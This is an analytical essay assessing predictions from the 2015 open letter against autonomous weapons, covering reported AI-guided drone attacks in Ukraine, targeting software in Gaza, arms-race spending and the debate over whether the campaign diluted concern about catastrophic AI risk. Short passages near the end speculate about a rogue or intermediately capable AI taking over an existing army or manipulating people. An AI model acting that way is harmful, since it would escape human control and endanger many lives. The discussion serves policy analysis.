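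These quadcopters would fit the letter's definition under any reading, and their use in 2024 would pass the first test with a year to spare. But Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the quadcopter test and probably won't, since it officially fields no such weapons. The Defence Ministry's rules still require a person to verify targets. Kokhanovskyy had little to gain from inventing a story that embarrasses his own government, but a drone maker benefits from a reputation for advanced technology. The piloted drones are also weak support for his account, because on a front line full of artillery and other drones, pictures of casualties do not show what caused them.

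Ukrainian investigators have physical evidence from a Russian drone attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. According to Meduza, the drones flew in a group of about six and transmitted no radio signals. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots, inside them. They say its unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and code showing which kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

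They believe an operator sent the drone to that petrol station and left the software to find a propane tank there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

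All of this evidence came through one side in the war. The New York Times photographed the computers in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna proves only that no one was steering the drone, which is also true of an old-fashioned cruise missile. The claim that the drone was autonomous depends on its code, which outsiders have not been able to examine.

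Even if the investigators are right, Zaporizhzhia is a borderline case. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose only among the tanks there. A lawyer could argue that an operator had selected those tanks as a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters had much more freedom, because the people who launched them did not know what the drones would find.

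More cases are likely. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones at Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July, has said that his country is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

### Gaza and Sudan

The AI system in Gaza that journalists have described in most detail recommends targets to people. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they had often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

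If the officers' account is accurate, the human decision was close to a formality, but Lavender would still fall outside the letter's definition. The letter predicted weapons that would attack without human approval, and did not warn about software whose recommendations people nearly always approve. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the software. Campaigners say that armies have tested or used autonomous weapons in Gaza as well as Ukraine, according to Stanciuc, but the public evidence from Gaza is much stronger for software that recommends targets.

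Drones have been a major weapon in Sudan's civil war since at least 2024. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, attacked Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, with drones for several days in May 2025. That September, a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people. Accounts of such attacks generally describe remotely piloted aircraft or drones flying to preset coordinates. An attacker doesn't need software that searches for targets to hit a fuel depot or a mosque, because buildings don't move.

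According to ABC News, campaigners said in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike independently had appeared in "select instances" in some conflicts but had not been widely rolled out. The campaigners were trying to persuade governments that the matter was urgent, so they had no reason to play it down.

### Who forecast best

The first prediction had several rivals, and most of them can now be compared with events.

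| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, citing experts | 2012 | Autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or 2032 to 2042 | Too slow |
| British defence ministry, as quoted in 2012 | By 2012 | Autonomous swarms could be available in 2025 | Close, though nobody has shown that the drones at Zaporizhzhia coordinated |
| Russell's colleagues in robotics | By 2015 | "18 months, tops" to build one | Plausible for a prototype, much too fast for use in war |
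| Russell and Tegmark | 2015 | Deployment feasible "within years, not decades" | First reported uses after about 9 and 11 years |
| Russian ambassador in Geneva | 2017 | Not for another 25 or 30 years | Russia itself appears to have used one in under 9 |
| Ganascia and colleagues | 2018 | Not within a few years, and perhaps never | Right at first, then probably wrong |

The robotics colleagues, unlike the others, estimated how long a team would need to build such a weapon, and the Turkish manufacturer did reveal the first Kargu in 2017. To adopt the weapon, an army also has to trust it, pay for it and decide that it is better than a remotely piloted drone.

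Ganascia and colleagues made the most detailed case for a long delay. They argued that engineers could never assemble the examples needed to train a machine to recognise a fighter without a uniform. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing, a machine trained on those photographs cannot either. They expected problems like this to delay autonomous weapons "perhaps indefinitely".

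Ganascia and colleagues may well be right about recognising fighters, but neither of the reported weapons had to do it. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters attacked everything in their area, and the Russian drone was looking for propane tanks. An army can avoid the hardest problem by choosing an easier target or sending the weapon where it does not care who is there. The Lieber Institute's article on the Kargu-2 describes a lawful version of this approach, in which commanders use such drones only where they expect no civilians. Even then, the drones would have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Ganascia and colleagues had assumed that armies would wait for software that could understand a situation, whereas Russell had expected them to accept a weapon that sometimes failed.

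### The race

The condition in the second prediction came true almost at once, when Robert Work put autonomy at the centre of American planning. Russian officials had already been citing American projects as a reason for their own. In its 2019 defence white paper, China accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" and announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the American deputy secretary of defense, launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, which she said would help overcome China's advantage in numbers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* reported in 2024 that China and Russia both planned to begin large-scale automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030.

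These governments are in an arms race, each justifying its programme by pointing to the others'. Funding has grown too. In its request for the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own budget heading for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion, about $9.4 billion of it for uncrewed aircraft. That is a lot for a young technology, though only a little over 1% of the whole defence request.

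The share of this spending that goes to autonomous weapons in the letter's sense is much harder to determine. The Pentagon's heading covers aircraft that navigate by themselves but leave the shooting to a person, as well as boats, underwater vehicles and software. According to press reports, Replicator had fielded hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline instead of the promised thousands, and many of them needed an operator to choose the target.

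The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to unite its drone efforts, is similarly ambiguous evidence. Stanciuc reports that the department set it up in October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A military that creates a command for something usually intends to buy more of it, but this command is not yet operating and is little evidence of what its weapons will be allowed to decide.

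Announcements in Ukraine need the same caution. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) describes a project to replace people on the battlefield with machines. Fedorov presented it in September with an AI-generated video of robots that do not exist. But his earlier Army of Drones also began as a slogan and a fundraising drive, and Ukraine went on to build millions of drones.

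Russell and Tegmark also expected a major power to pull ahead in the race and the rest to chase it. Instead, the greatest pressure towards autonomy since 2022 has come from the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which each side jams the other's drones, and Ukraine is not a major power in their sense. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will end human targeting completely. So far they have not, partly because engineers found a simpler answer to jamming. From 2024 both armies flew more and more drones on long fibre-optic cables, which no one can jam and which keep the pilot in control.

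The prediction was therefore right about military AI and drones in general. It is less certain whether there is a race in weapons that choose their own targets, because governments say little about what their software can do. The 2024 paper also described manufacturers and governments as often vague about this.

### Price and production

Drones have become cheap and plentiful faster than almost anyone expected in 2015. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, most of which cost a few hundred dollars each. In late 2025 the Pentagon announced a plan to buy 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each, and 150,000 more in a later round at about $2,300 each. A Kalashnikov can cost as much as a Ukrainian drone, so the letter's comparison of autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs is accurate on price, although nearly all of these drones are piloted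 rather than autonomous.

Drones with AI guidance are a small share of the total. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which track a target after a pilot picks it. The Pentagon contract was worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit, fifteen times the price that Aguirre assumed for a whole drone. The kits would have equipped fewer than 1% of the drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies were selling similar equipment, some of it much cheaper, so the total share of drones with AI guidance was higher.

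The computers are easy to obtain. The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but told reporters that it could not trace every unit that passed through resellers. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile. According to The Insider, the module's markings showed that it had been made in March 2025, three years after Western governments restricted such exports. This supports the letter's point that autonomous weapons need no scarce materials. It also suggests that controlling the weapons by restricting their parts would be difficult.

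The more expensive weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* include aircraft such as the American Valkyrie, which is meant to fly beside crewed fighters. Its manufacturer has claimed it could build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each. That is cheap for a combat aircraft, but few warlords could afford one. The paper also counts at least 24 models of loitering munition in 16 countries, and more than a dozen whose specifications suggest they could follow or attack individual people without an operator. Specifications are partly advertising, as the Kargu-2 showed, so they are better evidence of what companies think armies want than of what the weapons do.

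AI seems to have advanced furthest in defence against drones. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or blow up incoming drones, hit up to 95% of the time with AI assistance and account for nearly 30% of aerial kills. Their targets are easy to recognise in an open sky and have nobody on board. Walsh and Russell had both wanted to exempt weapons of this kind.

No country is known to make tens of thousands of weapons a year that search for and attack people or vehicles on their own. Software updates could change that quickly, and drone production figures would not show it.

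### Armed groups and dictators

Armed groups now use drones on several continents. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Hamas used drones to disable Israeli watchtowers on 7 October 2023. An al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel and drug cartels in Mexico have both bombed their enemies with quadcopters, and Yemen's Houthis have attacked ships and cities with long-range drones. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces also use drones.

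As far as is publicly known, people piloted these drones or programmed them to fly to a fixed point. The groups got what they wanted without autonomy, and the Kalashnikov comparison largely holds if "autonomous weapons" is replaced by "drones". Autonomous weapons may still reach armed groups later, because these groups usually copy equipment that armies have already made common, and armies have barely begun to use autonomous weapons.

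Libya comes closest to a counterexample. A state sent the Kargu-2, in breach of a UN embargo, to a coalition of forces that included militias. Russell and Tegmark had imagined weapons spreading through a black market, but a friendly government can supply them just as well, usually with training. Nobody has shown that the Kargu-2 chose its own targets in Libya, so the case illustrates how autonomous weapons could reach militias but does not establish that they have.

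A very literal reading of the letter's definition would include weapons that an armed group used nine years earlier. In July 2006 the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired anti-ship missiles with radar seekers, which search for a ship once they get near its expected position. One missile hit an Israeli warship, and another apparently settled on the wrong target and hit a merchant vessel with an Egyptian crew. Russell and Tegmark excluded such cases by exempting cruise missiles, and their prediction makes sense only for the small, cheap weapons they had in mind.

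There is no confirmed case of a government using autonomous weapons against its own people either. Soldiers operating piloted drones have been willing to carry out such attacks. Myanmar's junta has bombed villages and protests from drones and even from motorised paragliders, with the attacker flying overhead. The fear that machines would replace soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd applies only to rulers who are short of obedient soldiers, and such rulers have been rarer than they would need to be for the argument to hold. That could change in an uprising large enough to make soldiers reluctant to obey.

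### The public

The last prediction was the most hedged. Russell and Tegmark wrote only that AI weapons could "potentially" create a backlash, so the lack of one would not strictly disprove the prediction.

Americans have become more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found that 37% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. The increase came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, when no autonomous weapon was in the news. In 2025, about half told Pew that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming meaningful relationships, which are worries about software they use themselves. In the nine-country survey of January 2026, opposition to autonomous killing generally did not extend to other military uses of AI.

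Protests about weapons have targeted particular companies and contracts, as with Google and Project Maven, and have often come from AI developers. They did not slow the field. Investment in AI rose greatly after 2015, and by October 2025 ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users.

Military uses of AI have led to restrictions on civilian AI in another way. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* predicted in 2024 that governments would treat AI expertise and chips as military assets and restrict access to them. The United States had already begun to do this in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly because of what the Chinese army might do with them. Those rules have also hurt Chinese companies with no interest in weapons. The governments involved thought military AI was too valuable to share, and were not responding to public disgust.

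The prediction has not been fairly tested, though. It concerned weapons that kill people in some shocking way, and the public has seen very little of that. Three people died at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in a war that had already killed many thousands of civilians by ordinary means. A massacre by autonomous drones would be a much better test.

### The scorecard

| Forecast | Test | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
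|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment feasible "within years, not decades" | Used against people or vehicles by July 2025 | Kokhanovskyy's account of a 2024 test; a borderline Russian attack in July 2026; nothing conclusive from Libya | Probably right, but met on time only if Kokhanovskyy's account is true |
| A major power's push would start a global race | At least two rivals respond with large programmes | American, Chinese and Russian programmes that cite one another; $13.4 billion requested by the Pentagon for 2026 | Right about military AI and drones; cannot yet be judged for weapons that choose their own targets |
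| The weapons would become cheap and mass-produced | Several powers make tens of thousands a year, for a few thousand dollars each | Millions of cheap piloted drones; tens of thousands of kits that guide the final approach | Right about piloted drones; not yet true of autonomous weapons |
| They would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords | Used by an armed group, or by a ruler against his own people | Wide use of piloted and preset drones; the Kargu-2 delivered to Libya despite an embargo | No confirmed case; cannot yet be judged |
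| AI might suffer a public backlash | Opinion turns because of weapons, and governments restrict civilian AI | More public concern, mostly for other reasons; chip controls driven by military rivalry | Has not happened; cannot be judged until such weapons cause a well-known atrocity |

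## Whether the campaign broadened or diluted concern about catastrophic AI risk

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre of FLI tried to persuade effective altruists to take autonomous weapons more seriously. Effective altruists look for the causes where money and effort do the most good, and many rank catastrophic AI risk near the top. Aguirre had the impression that some considered weapons a side issue. His case and the replies to it contain two opposing claims about the campaign that followed the 2015 letter.

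One claim is that the campaign broadened concern about catastrophic AI risk by bringing it new people, legitimacy or institutions. The other is that it diluted that concern by using up attention, money or clarity on a different problem. AI safety has grown enormously since 2015 for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons, so its growth alone supports neither claim. More specific evidence would look like this:

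| | Evidence of broadening | Evidence of dilution |
|---|---|---|
| People | Supporters of a weapons ban went on to work on catastrophic risk | AI safety researchers left their work for the weapons campaign |
| Money | Donors came to AI safety through weapons | FLI spent a large share of its funds on weapons |
| Public understanding | Worry about weapons led people to worry about advanced AI | People confused the two dangers, or worried less about advanced AI |
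| Institutions | Rules on weapons became a basis for governing advanced AI | Governments dealt with weapons and neglected the larger risk |

If nobody can find evidence that the campaign either broadened or diluted concern about catastrophic AI risk, the letter probably made little difference. The campaign could also have done both, for example if it recruited many people who then misunderstood the danger.

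### Weapons as a rehearsal

Aguirre argued that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rivals may race to build either and neglect safety for fear of coming second. Governments will want to keep what they know secret. The systems may also surprise their makers, at first because they are incompetent and later because they are capable. Aguirre doubted that countries could improvise treaties and institutions once AGI was close, so he wanted them to start with the smaller problem of autonomous weapons.

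He thought weapons were the easiest place to start, since most AI researchers and much of the public opposed them and few companies had an interest in defending them. Negotiating over them would also give diplomats experience that civilian AI could not. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that has drawn up AI principles, tend to leave out military uses because that makes agreement easier. But military power might be the main thing at stake in a race to AGI.

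The closest technical parallel between autonomous weapons and advanced AI in general is the problem of obedience. A weapon that obeys every order will carry out an illegal one, but a weapon that can refuse orders may also refuse a legitimate order to stop. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty with advanced AI, because they want people to be able to correct it but do not want it to do whatever anyone asks.

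Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, drew the opposite lesson in a 2017 post on an effective altruism forum. He thought armies would be a good place to test AI, because safety and reliability requirements are strictest for machines that kill, and ethics panels and international watchdogs would be watching. He therefore wanted people who worry about AI to work with the military rather than try to ban its weapons. He disclosed that he had just started a research proposal for the Army Research Office. His argument fits a peacetime air force better than the war in Ukraine. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the quadcopters near Bakhmut attacked whatever they found and sent back no video, so engineers could learn little about safety from the test.

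Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated the dangers of advanced AI since 2009, doubted that a weapons treaty would be useful practice. One thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first AGI would come from an attempt to do science or sell services, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that weapons would then be a poorer precedent, but he wanted to prepare for several possible futures. So far the commenter's scenario has been closer to reality, since private companies build the most capable AI systems and armies buy from them.

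The same commenter feared that a weapons treaty would use up governments' willingness to accept rules on AI. Aguirre expected one agreement to make the next easier. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions support his view a little, because many of the same organisations and governments worked on both. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

As a rehearsal for negotiations on AGI, the talks on autonomous weapons have gone badly. Twelve years of talks have led only to a promise to "elaborate" an instrument, which is a poor sign for AGI if autonomous weapons are the easiest case. Aguirre may also have misjudged how easy the case was. One of his critics warned that agreement would become harder as the weapons proved useful in battle, which fits the experience since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Diplomats have at least seen again how a consensus rule lets one country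 hold up the rest, and negotiators on AGI could choose a different rule.

Another LessWrong commenter, who thought most regulation does more harm than good, objected that FLI had called for new rules without showing that a workable rule existed, and had relied on viral films and strong rhetoric. The commenter argued that if FLI lost people's trust over weapons, it would have less influence when it asked for rules on advanced AI. Aguirre replied that armies would adopt some policy on these weapons whether or not FLI took part. He thought the fair comparison was with arms treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which he said had left the biotechnology industry healthy and probably better regarded.

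Signature counts give a rough check on the prediction about trust. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has counted 34,378 signatures on the 2015 letter and 31,810 on its 2023 letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It has counted 134,015 on a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. FLI can clearly still gather supporters. But the counts exclude anyone put off by its methods, and the commenter was mainly worried about the trust of officials and of other people working on AI risk.

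### A small rise in the risk of a large war

Aguirre's other main argument was that replacing soldiers with machines saves the soldiers' lives but may make a catastrophic war between major powers slightly more likely. He tried to work out how large that increase in risk would have to be to outweigh the lives saved.

Suppose that a war fought by people would kill *N* soldiers, and that it has a probability *p*₁ of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *p*₁*M*. If machines replace the soldiers, nobody dies in the original war, but the probability of a nuclear war becomes *p*₂, so the expected number of deaths is *p*₂*M*. The change is:

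*p*₂*M* − (*N* + *p*₁*M*) = Δ*p* × *M* − *N*, where Δ*p* = *p*₂ − *p*₁.

The trade is bad when the increase in the probability of nuclear war is greater than the number of soldiers saved divided by the number of people at risk. With 50,000 soldiers saved and a billion people at risk, that threshold is one in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points. Any larger increase would, on average, kill more people than the machines saved.

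Aguirre started from the same two totals but gave the difference as (*p*₂ − *p*₁)(*M* − *N*), which does not follow from them. Under his formula, any increase in the risk makes the trade bad, however many soldiers the machines save, because *M* is larger than *N*. The formula would be right if *N* people died whenever the war stayed small, with or without machines, but then the machines would save nobody, which contradicts his premise. The error barely affects his conclusion, because the correct threshold is also very low.

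A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a more generous estimate of the benefit. Conflicts involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save around 650,000 lives over three decades. With a billion lives at risk in a nuclear war, a rise of 0.065 percentage points in the probability of one over the same period would cancel that benefit. Aguirre cited estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of a nuclear war between global powers over the next few decades. If the true figure were 5%, it would have to rise to 5.065%. The critic thought Aguirre had exaggerated the danger, but came to agree that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects on casualties.

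The same arithmetic can favour autonomous weapons. If they lowered the chance of a nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save another 50,000 lives on average. The result depends almost entirely on whether the weapons raise or lower that chance, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of an event that has never happened.

### Whether machines would make escalation likelier

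Gubrud's argument about speed is one reason to expect the risk to rise. Aguirre added that armies want to know exactly how their own weapons will behave, but an enemy can exploit a weapon whose behaviour it can predict. Designers therefore have a reason to make weapons more flexible, which also makes them harder for their owners to understand.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues were more concerned with politics. A government that sends machines against a weaker country loses fewer soldiers and so faces less opposition at home. Equally strong powers may be more willing to risk small clashes, some of which could grow into larger wars. Better engineering would not solve this problem, because governments can replace more soldiers as the machines improve. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assumed that the weapons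 would not increase civilian casualties, to show that the danger remains even then.

Bogosian answered that governments can forgive the loss of machines more easily, since a country can accept payment for a wrecked drone but not for a dead crew, so diplomats have a better chance of ending a clash between machines. He also pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles keep soldiers just as safe. Even if machines make war more tempting, a ban that permits remote control would leave most of the temptation in place. This is a good objection to the political argument for the letter's ban, but it does not apply to the arguments about speed and unpredictability, which depend on machines choosing targets on their own.

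He was less convincing when he argued that armies would put machines in charge only if the machines avoided errors at least as well as people do. An army that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may prefer a fast machine with worse judgement.

Two confrontations between the United States and Iran illustrate both sides of the argument, although people flew the drones remotely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the 150 deaths it might have caused were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and hours later its air defences mistakenly shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The first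 case supports Bogosian, while the second shows that an attack that puts no pilot at risk can still start a dangerous crisis, though the United States might have killed Soleimani even without drones.

Bogosian also estimated the effect on total deaths, using a figure that civilians make up half of war deaths. If machines replaced all the soldiers, each war would kill half as many people, so total deaths would rise only if the number of wars more than doubled. In his own model of how governments weigh the costs of war, total deaths would rise if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the total cost. He concluded that deaths could rise or fall. This is reasonable for ordinary wars, but it leaves out the rare war that could kill a billion people, which determines the result of Aguirre's calculation.

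Nobody can say whether autonomous weapons in general would make nuclear war more likely. An increase is most plausible where they threaten nuclear forces, for example if autonomous submarines hunted an enemy's nuclear-missile submarines. It is least plausible for the armed quadcopters in the letter's example, which threaten people on the ground but not a country's ability to retaliate.

### Drone swarms and human survival

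*Slaughterbots* struck some people as a distraction from the danger of AI that improves itself without limit. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, turned the arguments on both sides into four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk:

- AGI develops slowly compared with narrower kinds of AI and with manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
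- Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones.
- The world's armies come to treat swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

He concluded that swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but that autonomous weapons could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war. The first two conditions seem far from being met in 2026, because general-purpose AI has advanced very quickly and Ukraine's small attack drones still cost hundreds of dollars each.

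Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reached a similar conclusion. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within minutes to several years, a threshold well above Aguirre's example of 100,000 deaths. They thought production limits and costs would keep swarms from competing with existing weapons of mass destruction in the near term.

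Maas and colleagues were much more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, and described six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely. Some of the systems involved would help people command nuclear weapons but would not choose targets themselves, so the letter's ban would not cover them. The letter's supporters were therefore right that military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, but they focused on a kind less likely to cause one.

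Some LessWrong users thought weapons made no difference to the risk of extinction. One reasoned that if people can stop a rogue AI, it will not kill everyone even if it has weapons, and if they cannot stop it, it will be able to get weapons for itself. Bogosian had similarly argued that a superintelligent system could manipulate people, break into computers or build its own robots. Another user was less afraid of drone swarms and robot dogs with guns than of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023.

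This reasoning leaves out systems of intermediate capability. Such a system might be unable to build an army but able to take over an existing one. People might then fail to stop a system they could have stopped if it had been unarmed. The argument is much weaker if AI improves gradually than if it leaps suddenly to superintelligence.

### Who signed, and what FLI spent

The lists of signatories show that the 2015 letter reached beyond AI safety, but many of its best-known supporters had already signed the January letter. A copy of the weapons letter on Ecohustler lists 63 featured signatories. Twenty-three of them, including 18 of the 46 listed as AI and robotics researchers, also appear in the Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories to the January letter. At least one of the other 40, Tegmark, also signed in January, as CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015)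 confirms.

The January selection also included ten people from the two main research groups on advanced AI at the time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. None of the ten is among the featured names on the weapons letter. Some may have signed without FLI featuring them, so this does not show that they disagreed, but it suggests that FLI wanted to present the weapons letter as the work of mainstream AI researchers. People from CSER were more visible. According to CSER, its co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price and its advisers Hawking, Musk and Russell signed both letters.

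The case for broadening depends more on whether people who joined the campaign over weapons went on to take up catastrophic AI risk. Hinton and Bengio became leading voices on extinction risk in 2023, but both had signed the January letter before the one on weapons, and both attributed their change of mind mainly to progress in AI models. LeCun also signed both letters and has continued to dismiss fears of extinction. There is no well-known example of a campaigner who took up catastrophic AI risk because of the 2015 weapons letter.

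At least one person moved in the opposite direction, from concern about AGI to concern about autonomous weapons. Freitas-Groff's *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* responded to the company founders' letter of 2017. He wrote that books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had persuaded him that AGI was one of the most pressing global problems, and that keeping lethal weapons away from such a system therefore seemed very important. He wondered whether AI safety needed a popular movement. When a reader objected that campaigning might antagonise AI researchers and that the risks of AGI were hard to explain, he suggested supporting groups like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots but perhaps waiting before building a mass movement about AGI.

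The evidence on money is thin, but it does not suggest much dilution. In July 2015 FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The $104,000 for Roff and Article 36 was about 1.5% of that. FLI later paid for two films about autonomous weapons, and its staff spent time in Geneva and on the pledge. In 2015 FLI depended on volunteers, whose time was probably scarcer than its money, and Tegmark and his colleagues could have spent the weeks before the launch on other work. Money became less of a constraint in 2021, when the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave FLI a donation worth several hundred million dollars.

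### Skynet in the headlines

The clearest sign of dilution is in the press coverage. AFP and other outlets illustrated the letter with the Terminator films. *Musk, Wozniak and Hawking Urge Ban on Warfare AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Gibbs, 2015), in the Guardian, carried a picture whose caption described autonomous weapons "as depicted within the Terminator sci-fi franchise". International Business Times used a photograph of a robot arm from the second film, and Dvorsky's Gizmodo article, *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling for a Ban*, used an image from the latest one.

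The Next Web's *Musk and Hawking lead 1,000 strong call for AI weapons ban* (2015) began with the murderous aims of Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films, and presented Hawking's signature as following naturally from his earlier warning that AI could end the human race. An Associated Press story opened with a sober account of the arms race argument, but one website published it under the title *Say No to Skynet* (2015).

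Readers of these articles could easily have concluded that the scientists feared a robot rebellion. This was unhelpful to both the campaigners and AI safety researchers. Someone who thinks the danger comes from armed robots will expect a ban on them to remove it.

But this confusion predated the letter. Newspapers had illustrated AI stories with Terminator pictures for years, including stories about Hawking's warning in December 2014. The two letters also came out six months apart with the same host and famous signatories, so even a careful reporter had reason to connect them. Dvorsky, for example, reminded readers that FLI had issued a letter about the risks of AI earlier that year.

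### Military exemptions in AI laws

There is little sign that the campaign broadened the institutions that deal with AI. General laws on AI mostly do not cover weapons, and weapons talks have mostly not produced bodies that also deal with advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most capable general-purpose models partly because of their possible large-scale risks, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence.

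These exemptions support Aguirre's observation that civilian bodies avoid military questions. They are weak evidence that the campaign failed, because EU countries had long kept national security under their own control and would probably have insisted on the exemption anyway. Because of the exemptions, the weapons campaign and the effort to govern advanced AI have had to work through separate institutions. Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes in 2023 because of concern about new general-purpose models, not because of the talks in Geneva.

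The two concerns are closest on nuclear weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 to stop AI from launching them. Such a rule appeals both to people who fear an accidental war and to people who fear losing control of AI, and countries that intend to leave launch decisions to people anyway would give up little by accepting it.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

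Much of the disagreement about dilution rests on the assumption that people have a limited amount of concern about AI, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

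Reading items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, however, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. That drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

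These results make it less plausible that concern about AI is a fixed quantity. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes them as support for a general view that fears about AI tend to reinforce each other. But the experiments do not directly test whether the weapons campaign diluted concern about catastrophe. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi describe do not include weapons, and their experiments show the effects of reading about existential risk, whereas the complaint about the letter concerns the effect of reading about a nearer danger. They also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Ministers' time and newspaper space are limited, so attention can be scarce in institutions even if people can worry about two things at once.

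A study of campaign messages offers some support for starting with nearer dangers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the threat to their own lives. In their message tests with 1,063 people, concrete harms worked better. But the harms they emphasise are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, which people can imagine happening to them. For most people in rich countries, an attack by an autonomous weapon is nearly as remote as extinction. Some of the team work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have a professional interest in what the public responds to.

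The nine-country survey of January 2026 is less favorable to the idea that the campaign broadened concern, because people who saw greater risks in AI were no more opposed to its military uses. A single survey cannot show what a longer campaign might do, but there is little sign that ten years of publicity about killer robots led people to fear advanced AI.

### The complaint from the other side

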